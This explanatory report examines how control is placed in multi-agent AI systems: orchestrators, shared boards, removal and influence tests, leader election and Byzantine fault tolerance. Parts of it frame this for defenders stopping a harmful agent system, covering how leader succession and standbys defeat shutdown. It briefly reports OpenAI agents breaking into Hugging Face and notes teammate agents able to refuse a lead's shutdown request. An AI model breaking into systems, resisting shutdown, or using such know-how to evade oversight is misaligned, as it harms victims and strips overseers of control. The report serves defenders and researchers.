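# Central and Distributed Control in Systems of Many AI Agents

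## Agents, running copies and the question of a centre

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work in the same environment, usually on parts of one task. A familiar example is a coding assistant that gives parts of a job to helper agents. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, noted in March that coding agents now widely support this. Some multi-agent systems have a centre, which is one running program that decides what the rest do. In others, control passes from one program to another, or many programs make decisions at once and none is in charge. The everyday phrase "the AI" blurs this difference because it can mean a trained model, one running copy of that model, or all the copies together.

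### Models, agents and instances

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. Training produces a large file of numbers, the weights, which do nothing until a computer loads them and runs them on some text. The text the model works from at a given moment is its context, and the most it can take in at once is its context window. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes the bare model as a stateless generator of responses. It has no lasting memory and cannot act on anything outside itself.

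An agent is a model running in a loop in which it chooses actions, uses tools and reads the results. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, supplies the loop. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual parts of the scaffolding, including code that turns the model's output into actions, code that feeds observations back to the model, and connections to outside tools. Suppose an agent has to find out why a test fails. The model outputs a command to open a file. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the file's contents to the context, and the model uses this longer context to output another command. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer instead of a command.

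Qi and colleagues also write the loop in symbols. At step $t$ the agent has an observation $x_t$ and a memory $m_t$. After some reasoning and planning it takes an action $u_t$, and a tool returns a result $o_t$. The memory then becomes

$$m_{t+1} = \psi(m_t, h_t), \qquad h_t = (x_t, u_t, o_t),$$

where $\psi$ is whatever rule the system has for adding new experience to old. Two agents can therefore have identical weights and still act differently, because each has its own $m$.

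(Words like "chooses" and "plans" are shorthand. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that its output would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they make no claim of human-like cognition.)

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and its own start and end. One set of weights can serve many instances at the same time, much as several people can use the same word processor to work on different documents. The number of models is therefore a poor guide to the number of agents at work.

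### A coding assistant with five subagents

A developer has changed a program and wants the change checked before it is merged into the main code. She asks her coding assistant to look for five things: security holes, ordinary bugs, race conditions (errors that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order), unreliable tests, and code that will be hard to maintain. The assistant starts five agents, one for each point. It waits for their reports, closes the agents and writes her a summary. Each agent it started is a subagent, an agent that works as part of a larger system and is often started by another agent.

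This job is common. OpenAI's *Subagents* setup guide for Codex, the company's coding assistant, gives almost the same request as a worked example, with six points instead of five.

Splitting the work saves time and keeps unneeded detail out of the main agent's context. OpenAI's companion page on the ideas behind the feature, also titled *Subagents*, describes two problems with long sessions. In "context pollution", intermediate output buries the useful information, and in "context rot", performance declines as the conversation fills with less relevant detail. A subagent that reads forty files to find one security hole keeps the files in its own context and sends back a paragraph.

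Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding assistant Claude Code, documents how a subagent is created and run. The main agent writes a short message describing the task. Claude Code then creates a new instance, whose context holds that message, the subagent's own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. The context doesn't include the developer's conversation with the main agent, unless the subagent is what Anthropic calls a fork, which inherits the whole conversation so far. The new instance runs its own loop and sends its final report to the main agent. If a server error cuts the subagent off, the main agent is told of the failure and can have the work done again.

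Products differ in what happens after a subagent closes. In Claude Code, the main agent can resume a security reviewer that has finished, with the full record of its earlier steps. If the main agent asks for a second reviewer instead, it gets a fresh instance with none of the first one's history, so two subagents with the same name and instructions may have nothing else in common.

Subagents can start other subagents. The security reviewer, for instance, could start one for each weakness it finds, to confirm that the weakness is real. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation and 20 subagents running at once, with no limit on the total over a session. OpenAI's Codex defaults to a single layer and six open agent threads, and the company warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of new agents.

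### Three arrangements of the same job

In the story so far, the assistant is an orchestrator, an agent or program that a designer has assigned to divide the work and direct the other agents. Reid and colleagues describe this layout as a hub with spokes. The orchestrator has the whole task, while each worker gets one piece and generally can't see the rest, so a poor division of the work affects everything that follows. If the assistant forgets to ask about race conditions, no subagent is likely to look for them.

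The orchestrator is the agent designed to direct the others, while a coordinator is any agent that actually does so, whether or not a designer intended it. If the security subagent finds a serious hole and messages the other four to drop what they are doing and trace it, and they do, it has become a coordinator, though the assistant remains the orchestrator. Something like this could happen in Claude Code, where subagents can message one another if the main agent has named them.

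The same review could also run as a chain. One agent lists the parts of the program that the change affects. Another looks for bugs in those parts, a third checks whether the tests would catch them, a fourth uses these findings to review security, and a fifth writes the report. Qi and colleagues call this pattern sequential interaction, where each agent's output is the next agent's input. They consider it easy to trace but prone to carrying an early mistake through to the end. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a chain for work with distinct phases, such as design, implementation and testing.

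Agents that work in sequence can have a central agent directing them or none, and a diagram of the work would look the same in both cases. When Claude Code runs subagents one after another, each returns its results to the main agent, which passes on what it judges relevant. In another chain, each agent might pass its output directly to the next, in an order that a programmer set beforehand, so that no running agent directs the others.

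In the third arrangement, nobody assigns tasks. Someone posts the five checks on a board that five agents read. Each agent claims a check, posts what it finds, reads what the others have posted and moves on to any check that is still open. An agent that sees "security: claimed" picks another check without being told to. The board is a shared record, meaning a place where agents coordinate by reading and writing. A repository or file store can also serve as one.

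Claude Code has a working version of this, as an experimental feature that is off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes "teammates" that share a list of tasks, each marked pending, in progress or completed. A teammate that finishes one task can pick up the next free one by itself, and a file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task at once. Teammates also message each other directly. In one of Anthropic's examples, five teammates investigate rival explanations for why an app exits too early, try to disprove one another's theories, and record any consensus they reach in a shared document.

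These teammates are only partly peers. The session that starts the team is its lead. It creates the tasks, starts the teammates and remains the lead for as long as it runs, with no way to transfer the role. But when the lead asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate can refuse and give a reason. Agents are more fully peers in what Reid and colleagues call a collaborative swarm, where they share a goal, have no central control and divide the task among themselves.

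Agents may act alike even when they exchange no messages and share no board. If all five reviewers run on the same weights, they may all overlook the same kind of bug. A common cause is something all the agents share, such as weights or instructions, that makes them act alike without communicating. It is easy to mistake for coordination. A shared dependency, by contrast, is a resource that many parts need, such as a server, a credential or a message channel. All five reviewers would stop without the server that runs the model, but the server does not determine what they review.

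### Centralised, decentralised and distributed

The usual words for these differences come from communications engineering. Baran's RAND Corporation memorandum *On Distributed Communications* (1964) compared distributed networks with more centralised ones under enemy attack on their nodes, links or both. A *centralised* network connects every node to one central node. A *decentralised* network has several linked clusters of nodes, each with its own local centre. A *distributed* network has no hierarchy, so it has no node that most of the others depend on for their connections.

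The assistant with its five subagents is centralised in this sense. Two lead agents that trade summaries, each with a few workers, would be decentralised. Five agents that message one another freely, with no lead, would be distributed.

Writers on AI agents use "decentralised" and "distributed" loosely. Reid and colleagues define their category "distributed autonomous task force" as a decentralised network. Under the heading of distributed orchestration, Qi and colleagues describe several systems as decentralised. Neither usage causes trouble within its own text, but a reader who meets "decentralised" in this literature cannot tell from the word whether the system has several centres or none.

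There is a further difficulty, and it seems to me the more serious one for anybody who wants to know who is in charge.

 

The engineers' terms describe wiring, meaning which nodes can reach which, while control depends on whose decisions the others follow. The five peers and their board form a star network, with every message passing through the board at the centre, but the board makes no decisions. An orchestrator can also direct agents that are all free to message one another, so a system can have central control without central wiring.

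Two terms describe how a system is controlled, separately from how its parts are connected. A controlling process is a single running process whose decisions determine what the rest of the system does. A diffuse system has no controlling process, and its parts respond to local information and influence each other. The peers at the board form a diffuse system if no lead agent directs them. So do the two lead agents that trade summaries, as long as neither decides for the other.

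### Three questions, and who needs the answers

Control may stay in one process, move between processes, or belong to none. A design document gives a first indication of where control sits, but the running system may work differently, as when the security subagent takes over the review.

The five reviewers need only information from each other, so they have little to compete over. If they are also allowed to repair what they find, two of them may edit the same file and overwrite each other's work, as Anthropic warns in its instructions for teams. Reid and colleagues describe a further case, in which agents from different departments of one company draw on the same limited resources and each agent's objective can conflict with the company's.

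Closing the assistant to stop the system while its five subagents are working may end the review, or it may leave some subagents running with no agent to report to. If the agents are peers sharing a board, there is no obvious one to close first.

Operators, the people who deploy such systems, need the answers because checking each agent separately is not enough. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their example is a supply chain in which a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A purchasing agent accepts the figure and places rush orders for materials. An operator who knows how the figure is passed from agent to agent knows where to check it.

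After an incident, investigators have to work out which agent did what, as they did when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Qi and colleagues explain that finding the responsible agent and the decisive step by hand becomes impractical as an error passes through many rounds of interaction and the record grows long. If an orchestrator directed the agents, investigators would naturally start with the instructions it sent, but among peers there may be no such instructions, only a sequence of posts that each agent reacted to.

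Defenders have to stop a system that is doing harm, perhaps while it is still running. Baran wanted a network that would keep working while an enemy destroyed parts of it, and the defender is in the position of that enemy. If there is time to shut off only one thing, the defender must choose among an agent that seems to be giving orders, the board that all the agents read, and the credential that gives them access.

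## What it means for one process to be in control

Any of the defender's three targets might be taken for the centre of the system, although a board and a credential make no decisions. "Centre" has at least five meanings, and a system can have a centre in one sense but not in the others.

### Five meanings of "the centre"

An agent can give orders to others without being central in any other way. In a team of agents that repairs a program, for example, one agent may tell the others which bug to fix next, but the others can still message each other directly and merge their repairs without asking it. They may also run on different models, on servers that belong to different companies.

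An agent can give orders without being in control. In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Dahl treated power as a relation between people. Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* quotes Dahl's starting intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By that standard, an agent that issues a hundred orders a day has no power if the others ignore them or would have done the same things anyway.

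In another team, nobody assigns work, but the release agent has a veto because it must approve each repair before it enters the main code. Tian, Luo and colleagues (2025) give a simple model of a veto in *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Their example is an agent gateway, a checkpoint for messages between systems. A rule $\Pi$ returns 1 for a message that policy permits and 0 for any other, and the gateway blocks every message that gets a 0. All these messages pass through the gateway, whereas the agents in the repair team discuss their work without going through the release agent.

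Whether a veto amounts to control depends on how much it rules out. Riker describes a view on which power is essentially the ability to restrict outcomes, and on that view the release agent has some power. It can block bad repairs but can't make the other agents write a good one. However, if it refused every repair except one, and the others kept trying until they produced it, the release agent would determine the result without giving an order.

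A process can also be central because information passes through it. For example, an agent might translate between reviewers working in English and reviewers working in Chinese, passing on every message in full. It gives no orders and refuses nothing, but its mistakes still spread. Tian and colleagues describe a hub agent whose latest output forms part of the input of every agent that depends on it, so one error by the hub can mislead all of them at the next step. The translator would begin to direct the others only if it chose what to pass on.

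A common cause produces similar behaviour with no messages at all. Tian and colleagues show how much difference this makes when agents vote. If each of $k$ agents is wrong with probability $e$, less than one half, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

$$\exp\left(-2k\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-e\right)^2\right).$$

For a hundred agents that are each wrong 30% of the time, this comes to about 1 in 3,000. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority vote is wrong 30% of the time. Tian and colleagues also trained groups of up to 15 small classifiers, each on 100 examples, and varied how many examples they shared. The majority vote got worse as the overlap grew, and with identical data a group did no better than a single classifier. These were not language-model agents, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate its size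 in agent teams. Shared weights and instructions can make agents err together as if under command, but neither is a process controlling them during the run, because the weights are a file and the instructions were written before the run began.

Suppose five agents share one dependency, a server on which they all rent space. They work for five companies, run on different models and do unrelated tasks. They exchange no messages, take no orders and need nobody's approval. When the server fails, they all stop. The server itself makes no decisions, though the people who can switch it off have a veto over the agents.

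So a system can have both a common cause and a shared dependency without having a controlling process. An agent that gives orders, holds a veto or relays messages is at least a running process that could control the rest, and experiments can test whether it does.

### The removal test

The most direct experiment is to take a part away and see what happens. Let $N$ be the set of all parts of a system and $V(N)$ its performance, for example the number of files it checks in an hour. The effect of part $i$ is

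$$\Delta_i = V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

the performance of the whole system minus its performance without $i$. Researchers call this leave-one-out. Some systems replace what they have lost, so the removal test measures $\Delta_i$ twice, at once and again after the recovery time, which is how long the system takes to regain its function. If the system never recovers, the second measurement comes after a fixed wait, long enough for any takeover the designers planned.

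Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, also removed agents from working teams but didn't make the second measurement. Each team had four or five specialised agents, and some also had an orchestrator. In the main experiments all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, and the tasks included a planning game based on Minecraft (PlanCraft), office work (WorkBench) and competitive programming (LiveCodeBench). In teams with an orchestrator, every combination of agents that lacked it scored low or zero. But in the programming tasks, the team couldn't do without the Coder. Removing agents therefore shows which ones a system needs, but those aren't necessarily the ones in control.

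Removing an agent can also improve performance, because some agents hinder the system. On WorkBench, removing the single agent selected using the removal scores raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) by 26.5%.

Removing agents and rerunning the work takes a lot of compute, so Lu and colleagues tried asking language models to predict the result instead. On PlanCraft, the predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the models predicted that a reduced team would succeed when it failed. Stronger models were not consistently more accurate.

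### An invented example with seven agents

Here is an invented example. Seven agents check files, and $V$ is the number they check per hour.

In the star, one orchestrator hands out files one at a time to six workers, who each check ten files an hour. The second team is also a star, but one of its six workers doubles as a standby, which takes over if it hears nothing from the orchestrator for ten minutes. In the third team, seven peers claim files on a board. Reading the board takes time, so each peer checks only eight files an hour. "At once" means as soon as the agents have finished the files they are working on. The later measurement comes just after the standby's ten-minute wait ends.

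| Arrangement | Files per hour | Part removed | Loss at once | Loss after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 60 | Orchestrator | 60 | 60 |
| Star | 60 | Any worker | 10 | 10 |
| Star with a standby | 60 | Orchestrator | 60 | 10 |
| Star with a standby | 60 | Standby | 10 | 10 |
| Star with a standby | 60 | Orchestrator and standby | 60 | 60 |
| Peers on a board | 56 | Any peer | 8 | 8 |
| Peers on a board | 56 | The board | 56 | 56 |

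In the plain star, removing the orchestrator stops the work permanently. Anthropic's agent teams are similar in that the lead can't transfer its role. With a standby, the work stops for only ten minutes. The standby then takes over, the five remaining workers check 50 files an hour, and output is no lower than if the team had lost a worker instead. A defender who measured output only during the stoppage would report success, while one who measured it only afterwards might conclude that the team had never had a leader.

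No peer matters more than another. The peers depend on the board as much as the plain star depends on its orchestrator, but the board makes no decisions. The removal test therefore measures dependence. Testing for control also requires changing what a part decides and seeing whether the others follow. If the orchestrator hands out the files in reverse order, the workers check them in reverse order. An intruder who marked every file on the board as done would also change what the peers do, but the intruder would have made that decision, not the board.

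In the plain star, the losses add up to 120 files an hour, twice what the team checks, because every file needs both the orchestrator and a worker. The losses therefore can't be treated as shares of the output either.

### Cases in which removal misleads

If the star has a second standby, either standby can take over, so removing one of them reduces output by ten files an hour, the same as removing a worker that could never direct anything. Lu and colleagues found a real case of this on WorkBench, where two agents had the same role, handling customer records and email. The second added nothing to what the first could do, and leave-one-out assigned near-zero importance to most of the team. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that leave-one-out fails for cloned agents because when either clone is removed,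 the other still does the job.

A standard remedy comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how a group's members share what they produce together. The Shapley value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[V\big(B_i(\pi) \text{ with } i\big) - V\big(B_i(\pi)\big)\Big],$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $\pi$ runs through the $n!$ orders in which they could join the team, and $B_i(\pi)$ is the set of agents that join before $i$. In words, assemble the team one agent at a time, note how much the performance rises when $i$ joins, and average over every possible order of joining. Suppose all that matters is whether the team has somebody able to direct it, and score this 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The orchestrator and its two standbys each get a leave-one-out score of 0. Each gets a Shapley value of one third, because whichever joins first raises the score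 to 1, and each is first in a third of the orders.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using Shapley values to train teams of agents, and claims that an agent earns almost no marginal credit for copying another agent's work. This is true when the copy joins after the original, but Shapley values average over every order in which the agents could join, so two exact duplicates split the credit equally.

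Shapley values take many runs to compute because seven agents form 128 subsets, while leave-one-out needs only eight runs. Lu and colleagues found that leave-one-out used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens than the methods that try many subsets. It often ranked agents in a similar order to those methods, with a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the kind of intervention. On WorkBench, which has a duplicated role, the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. A defender may have little use for an average over subsets, and knowing the smallest group whose removal stops the work for good would help more. Here that group is the orchestrator and both standbys. A defender who doesn't know which agents are the standbys might have to try all 35 groups of three to find it.

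The removal test can also miss a leader's power when the leader orders only what everyone would have done anyway. Each morning, a lead agent posts an order to start with the security files, and six agents do so. Their standing instructions already contain the same rule, so they would start with those files even if the lead disappeared, and the test gives a loss of zero. Whether the lead has power depends on what the agents would have done if it had posted a different order. If they would have obeyed, the lead has power that it hasn't yet used. Otherwise, it only announces the rule, and the common instructions fully explain what the agents do.

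Political theorists have argued over the same distinction. Dowding, quoted in *power and luck* (2012), treats power as a disposition. How lucky or decisive people are depends on what everyone else happens to want, but their power stays the same. Identifying that power means considering what would happen if those preferences changed. A lead agent that gets its way because every other agent already agrees may simply be lucky.

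The way to tell is to change the order, on a copy of the system if the real one is doing anything that matters. Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, automated a test of this kind. Their method runs a team on a typical request, then takes one agent's output and has a language model rewrite it to be as different as possible while still answering the agent's input. The rest of the work runs again from there. An agent's influence score is

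$$\alpha\,(\mathrm{FOC} - \mathrm{AF}\cdot\mathrm{AOC}) + \beta\,\mathrm{WC},$$

where FOC is the change in the team's final output and AOC the change made to the agent's own output. AF is the share of the run that the change could still affect, and WC measures how far the sequence of active agents changed. Giloni and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6 and $\beta$ to 0.4. For the question of control, WC is the more telling part. A copy editor at the end of a chain can alter the final output a great deal without affecting what any other agent does.

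Removing an agent and changing its output can have quite different effects. Jiang and colleagues tried both on a team of agents that answers medical questions. When they removed agents one at a time, 78% of the total loss came from removing the agent that recommends the next step. When they planted serious errors instead, the loss was split almost evenly among that agent, the one that collects the facts of the case and the one that assesses risk. They explain such gaps by the ability of later agents to sometimes rebuild what a missing agent would have supplied. Later agents seem less able to detect another agent's errors.

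In another of their teams, several specialists worked in parallel and a last agent merged and formatted the results. The last agent contributed hardly any content, but the team's score dropped sharply when that agent was deliberately disrupted. This result would be more useful than the removal test to an attacker, or to a defender deciding which agent to watch.

### The role and its occupant

In some systems, one agent almost always directs the others, but the system can lose any agent that holds this role. When the leader stops, another agent takes over, either by a fixed order of succession or by leader election, in which the processes choose a replacement among themselves. Once the system has recovered, losing a leader has done about as much harm as losing a worker. Removing each agent in turn would therefore show that the system needs no particular agent, even though it has a leader.

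We should distinguish the role of directing from the instance that fills it. Lu and colleagues separated the two by comparing the effect of removing an agent with that of replacing the model behind it while keeping its role, instructions, tools and links. They measured how evenly importance was spread across the team, on a scale where 1 means that all agents matter equally and values near 0 mean that one agent accounts for nearly all the importance. In PlanCraft teams with a central orchestrator, the figure was 0.58 under removal and 0.93 under replacement. This suggests that those teams badly needed an orchestrator but depended little on which model filled the role. Among peers, the order reversed, with 0.71 under removal and 0.47 under replacement.

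The result comes from one planning game and one substitute, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Lu and colleagues point out that replacement scores depend on the substitute chosen, and a much weaker one might have made the orchestrator's role look more important. Still, the result is what one would expect if many capable models can do the orchestrator's job.

Whether such a system has a controlling process depends on the period in question. It probably has one during any ten minutes, but over a week thirty processes may have held that role in turn. A defender therefore can't eliminate the role by shutting down one process. The defender would have to prevent succession, for instance by blocking the messages in which a new leader announces itself, or remove every agent that could take over before any of them does.

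### Counting messages and mapping links

Investigators can't run experiments on a system that has stopped, so they have to rely on its logs. Counting messages is the easiest way to use logs, but it isn't a reliable way to tell which process was in control. In the invented star, the orchestrator sends 60 assignments an hour and receives 60 reports, so it takes part in all 120 messages. A relay that only passed messages between the orchestrator and the workers would also handle all 120. The release agent with the veto might send just one message a week, and that message might decide whether a month of work is released.

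Counting only orders would exclude the relay, but it would count the herald as fully in control. Dahl and two colleagues faced the same problem when they used roll-call votes to rank 34 United States senators by their influence on legislation. Knowt's *Notes on The Concept of Power by Robert*, a student summary of Dahl's paper, describes what it calls the chameleon problem, in which a senator who always votes with the majority can look influential without having any influence. Likewise, an agent that waits to see what the others are doing and then orders them to do it would look influential in a log.

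Network centrality uses a map instead of a count, with agents as points and the channels between them as lines. Betweenness centrality measures how often a point lies on the shortest path between two others. In the invented star, the six workers form 15 pairs, and the orchestrator lies between all of them. The seven peers form 21 pairs, and the board lies between all of those, so the board scores higher than the orchestrator. If the workers in the star can also message one another, every pair has a direct link and the orchestrator's betweenness falls to zero, even though it gives exactly the same orders as before.

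Eigenvector centrality rates a point by how central its neighbours are, and would give all seven agents the same score in that last case. Both measures describe how the points are connected, so they help predict whether the remaining points can still reach each other after some are lost. Percolation theory studies this problem.

Giloni and colleagues compared both measures with their own method on 30 small systems of agents. The true ranking of agents by influence is unknown, so they used a stand-in, a statistical model fitted to 150 recorded runs for each function a system performs. In systems with an orchestrator, centrality unsurprisingly always matched the stand-in on the most influential agent, but it never matched on the top two. Their own method matched on the top two 65.5% of the time. Other systems had a router, an agent that only picks one of several fixed chains for each request.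 Centrality is a poor guide to influence in these systems because it is calculated from all the chains, while each run uses only one. It never picked the same top agent as the stand-in, whereas the method that changes outputs did so in 93.3% of cases.

In simple chains, where the agents run in the order the diagram shows, eigenvector centrality identified the top agent more often than the paper's method (48% against 35%). Investigators who have only a diagram and a log can learn something about which agent controls a fixed chain. For a system that chooses its own path, they would need to know what the agents would have done if the messages had been different.

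### Goals, knowledge, planning and action in different places

All these tests are meant to find the part that decides, but there may be no single such part. *decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, breaks agency into four components: goals, knowledge of the situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to act. These come together in a person, but the essay argues that they don't have to, much as Minsky and Dennett had argued that a mind needs no single part in charge. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the doctor supplies the knowledge, the plan and the action, while the goals are the patient's. A public company's goal is to make money for its shareholders, and its plans come from a board of directors.

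The repair team could be organised in the same way. A text file contains the goal, the repository holds what the team has learned about the program, a planning agent writes the plans, and five workers carry them out. If the workers share one tool for changing code, removing the file, the repository, the planner or the tool stops the repairs, so by the removal test the team would have four centres. Changing the parts is more informative than removing them. A new goal in the file redirects every agent, but the file is not a process, and someone must have edited it. A different plan also redirects all the workers, as long as it serves the goal, so the planner is the best candidate for a controlling process. Even so, an agent that wrote false findings into the repository could steer the planner without giving an order.

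One reader of the essay objected that the components are hard to separate. What an agent needs to know depends on its goal, and a competent agent makes plans to learn more and acts on them. When the repair team's planner doesn't know why a test fails, it has to judge whether the cause is worth knowing, ask a worker to look, and decide when it has heard enough. Finding the cause therefore involves goals, knowledge, planning and action. The reader, whose examples included bureaucracies, also expected parts mixed at random to work less well than parts that had developed together, but found it hard to say how much less.

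Integrating the parts of a system doesn't require one part to control the rest. Integration involves two jobs. The first is carrying things between the parts, such as the goal to the planner and the plan to the workers. The essay leaves this to scaffolding, which can be as simple as a fixed file format, and a file format doesn't control the agents. The second job is settling what to do when a plan conflicts with the goal or two findings contradict each other. This requires decisions, but one process doesn't have to make them all. The planner can choose the next bug, a worker can decide to read another file, and a testing agent can judge whether the repair is good enough.

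The objection does show that dividing agency has a drawback, though nobody seems to have measured it. A year later, a co-author wrote that the essay asked far more questions than it answered. It is easier to tell what controls a particular system, because one can list the decisions that settle conflicts and see which process makes each of them. Sometimes that process will be a short loop in the scaffolding that sends a repair back to the planner when a test fails and picks the next job when it passes. The loop has no goals of its own, contains almost no information about the code and may send fewer words than any agent in the team, but it is the controlling process if its choices determine what all the agents do next.

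## How agents coordinate with and without an orchestrator

Every team of agents has to settle who does each task, how to combine the results, and what to do when an agent stops responding. One process, the orchestrator, can decide this for the others, or the agents can decide among themselves by bidding for tasks, writing on a shared board or electing a leader. Engineers developed most of these methods for ordinary computers long before language models existed, and proved that some of them cannot do certain things.

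### Planning, delegating and merging

Each time the workers report, an orchestrator either merges their results or sends out more work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an orchestrator's design also determines how to combine the workers' outputs, whether the orchestrator can override them, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when to stop. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to research a company merger. One worker covers regulation and news, another reads the official filings, and a third assesses the effect on operations. The orchestrator then writes a single answer from the three reports.

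Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, describe the choice of the next worker in terms of probability. At each step the orchestrator gives worker $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being the right one to call, based on everything in its context so far. Its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

With seven workers, $H$ is 0 when the orchestrator assigns all the probability to one worker and about 2.8 bits when it assigns each the same probability. The chosen worker's output is then added to the context the orchestrator uses to make its next choice, so that context grows with every report.

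### Bidding for tasks

An orchestrator needs information about what each worker is good at. In the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, the workers supply it themselves.

Suppose an agent in the repair team has a failing test that it can't explain. It announces the task, the skills required, what a bid should contain and the deadline. One agent has already read the relevant code and bids ten minutes. Another would have to start from nothing and bids forty. The announcing agent, which the protocol calls the manager, awards the contract to the agent that bid ten minutes, which reports back when it has finished. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too.

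Each task therefore has a central manager, but the system as a whole may not, since an agent can manage one task while working as a contractor on another. If only one agent ever announces tasks, though, that agent is an orchestrator that asks for estimates before assigning them.

Bidding takes more messages than direct assignment. In the previous section's invented star, each file needs one assignment and one report. With bidding, each file needs six announcements, up to six bids, an award and a report, so 60 files an hour would take up to 840 messages instead of 120. The extra traffic is worthwhile only if the agents differ in ways that matter to the task. Agents with the same weights and tools differ mainly in what they have already read and how busy they are. Their bids may also be poor estimates, and an agent that bids too low faces no penalty unless the designer has added one.

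### Working from a shared record

A shared board like the one the five code reviewers used removes the need for a manager. Researchers built speech-recognition programs this way in the 1970s and called the designs blackboard systems. Kim and colleagues point out that the classical versions assumed structured messages, so they apply less directly to agents that write ordinary language.

If two agents see that a task is free at the same moment, both may mark it as claimed and start work. To prevent this, checking and claiming must be a single indivisible operation. Claude Code's agent teams use a file lock for this purpose.

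An agent may also claim a task and then crash, leaving the task claimed forever. Designers can prevent this with a lease, a claim that expires after, say, twenty minutes unless the agent renews it. But an agent that misses the renewal may only be slow. If it is still working at minute 21, a second agent will take over the task and the two may overwrite each other's files. A longer lease makes this rarer but leaves tasks idle for longer after a real crash. No lease length solves the problem completely, because agents that rely only on messages can't distinguish a slow agent from a crashed one.

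A board also needs fewer connections than linking every pair of agents directly. For $n$ agents, a separate board that all of them can reach needs $n$ links, a star with one agent at the hub needs $n-1$, and linking every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$. With 1,200 agents, the board needs 1,200 links and the star needs 1,199, while direct links between all pairs total 719,400, about 600 times as many.

If each of the 1,200 agents posts one message and reads everyone else's, together they read more than 1.4 million messages. A large team therefore needs separate threads, search or agents that summarise. A summarising agent chooses what to pass on, so it could come to direct the team.

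### Electing a leader

Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, is a protocol for keeping identical copies of a log on several servers. One server leads, and the others replace it if it fails.

Raft divides time into numbered terms. The leader sends the other servers, its followers, regular messages to show that it is running. Each follower has a timer, set randomly and typically to between 150 and 300 milliseconds, which restarts whenever one of these messages arrives. If the timer runs out, the follower assumes the leader has failed. It starts a new term, votes for itself and asks the other servers for their votes. Each server has one vote per term and refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. A candidate becomes leader if it gets votes from more than half of the servers, with those that are down counted in the total.

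Suppose server A leads a group of five servers, A to E, in term 4 and then crashes. C's timer runs out first, so C starts term 5, votes for itself and gets votes from B and D. With three of the five votes, C becomes leader. When A restarts and tries to carry on as leader, the replies show a higher term number and A becomes a follower. If C and E had timed out together, each might have won two votes, leaving neither with a majority. The servers would then have set new random timers and tried again in term 6.

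The majority rule prevents two leaders in the same term. Any two majorities of five servers share at least one server, and that server can vote only once per term. Two servers can still act as leader at once in different terms. If a network fault cuts A and B off from the rest, A may continue in term 4 while C wins term 5. But a new log entry takes effect only after a majority has stored it. A can reach only B, so nothing it adds will take effect.

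Except during an election, one server, the leader, controls the log, but no server holds that role permanently. The leader decides only the order in which commands enter the log, and the commands come from outside. A team of agents could use such a log to record which of them is coordinator, and the coordinator's powers would depend on the rest of the design.

A group of five servers can lose two and still form a majority. If a third crashes, the log stops growing until one comes back. In general, tolerating $f$ crashes takes $2f+1$ servers. With a sixth server, the group can still lose only two, because a majority is then four.

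In a system of 1,200 agents, five servers could elect the leader and keep a record of who it is for all the agents to consult. Every agent would then depend on those servers, and if three of them failed, the system couldn't elect another leader. The servers also need to reach each other without going through the leader. In a plain star network, every link runs through the hub, so if the hub fails, the remaining agents can't communicate to hold an election.

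### What agreement protocols cannot do

Raft assumes that servers may crash but do not send false information. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease addressed the case where some do in "The Byzantine Generals Problem", which describes generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Engineers have since called such faults Byzantine.

Three agents can't reliably reach agreement if one of them may lie. Suppose a lead agent tells B to merge a repair and tells C to wait, and C truthfully tells B that the lead said to wait. B would have received the same two messages if the lead had told both agents to merge and C had lied, so B can't tell which of them lied.

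By the classical result, a group needs at least $3f+1$ processes to tolerate $f$ liars. A rough count shows why. In a group of $n$, a process can't safely wait for more than $n-f$ replies, because the liars may stay silent. But the $f$ missing replies may all belong to honest processes that are slow, in which case all $f$ liars are among those that replied. Then only $n-2f$ of the replies are honest, and they outnumber the lies only if $n > 3f$. Tolerating one liar therefore requires four processes, and a group of 1,200 could tolerate 399. The limit is looser if signatures can't be forged and messages arrive within a known time.

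These figures could make a system of many copies of one model look safer than it is. The protocol tolerates only a limited number of faulty processes at once, and a text that fools one copy may fool most of the others. The protocol also ensures only that the honest processes reach the same answer, not that the answer is correct.

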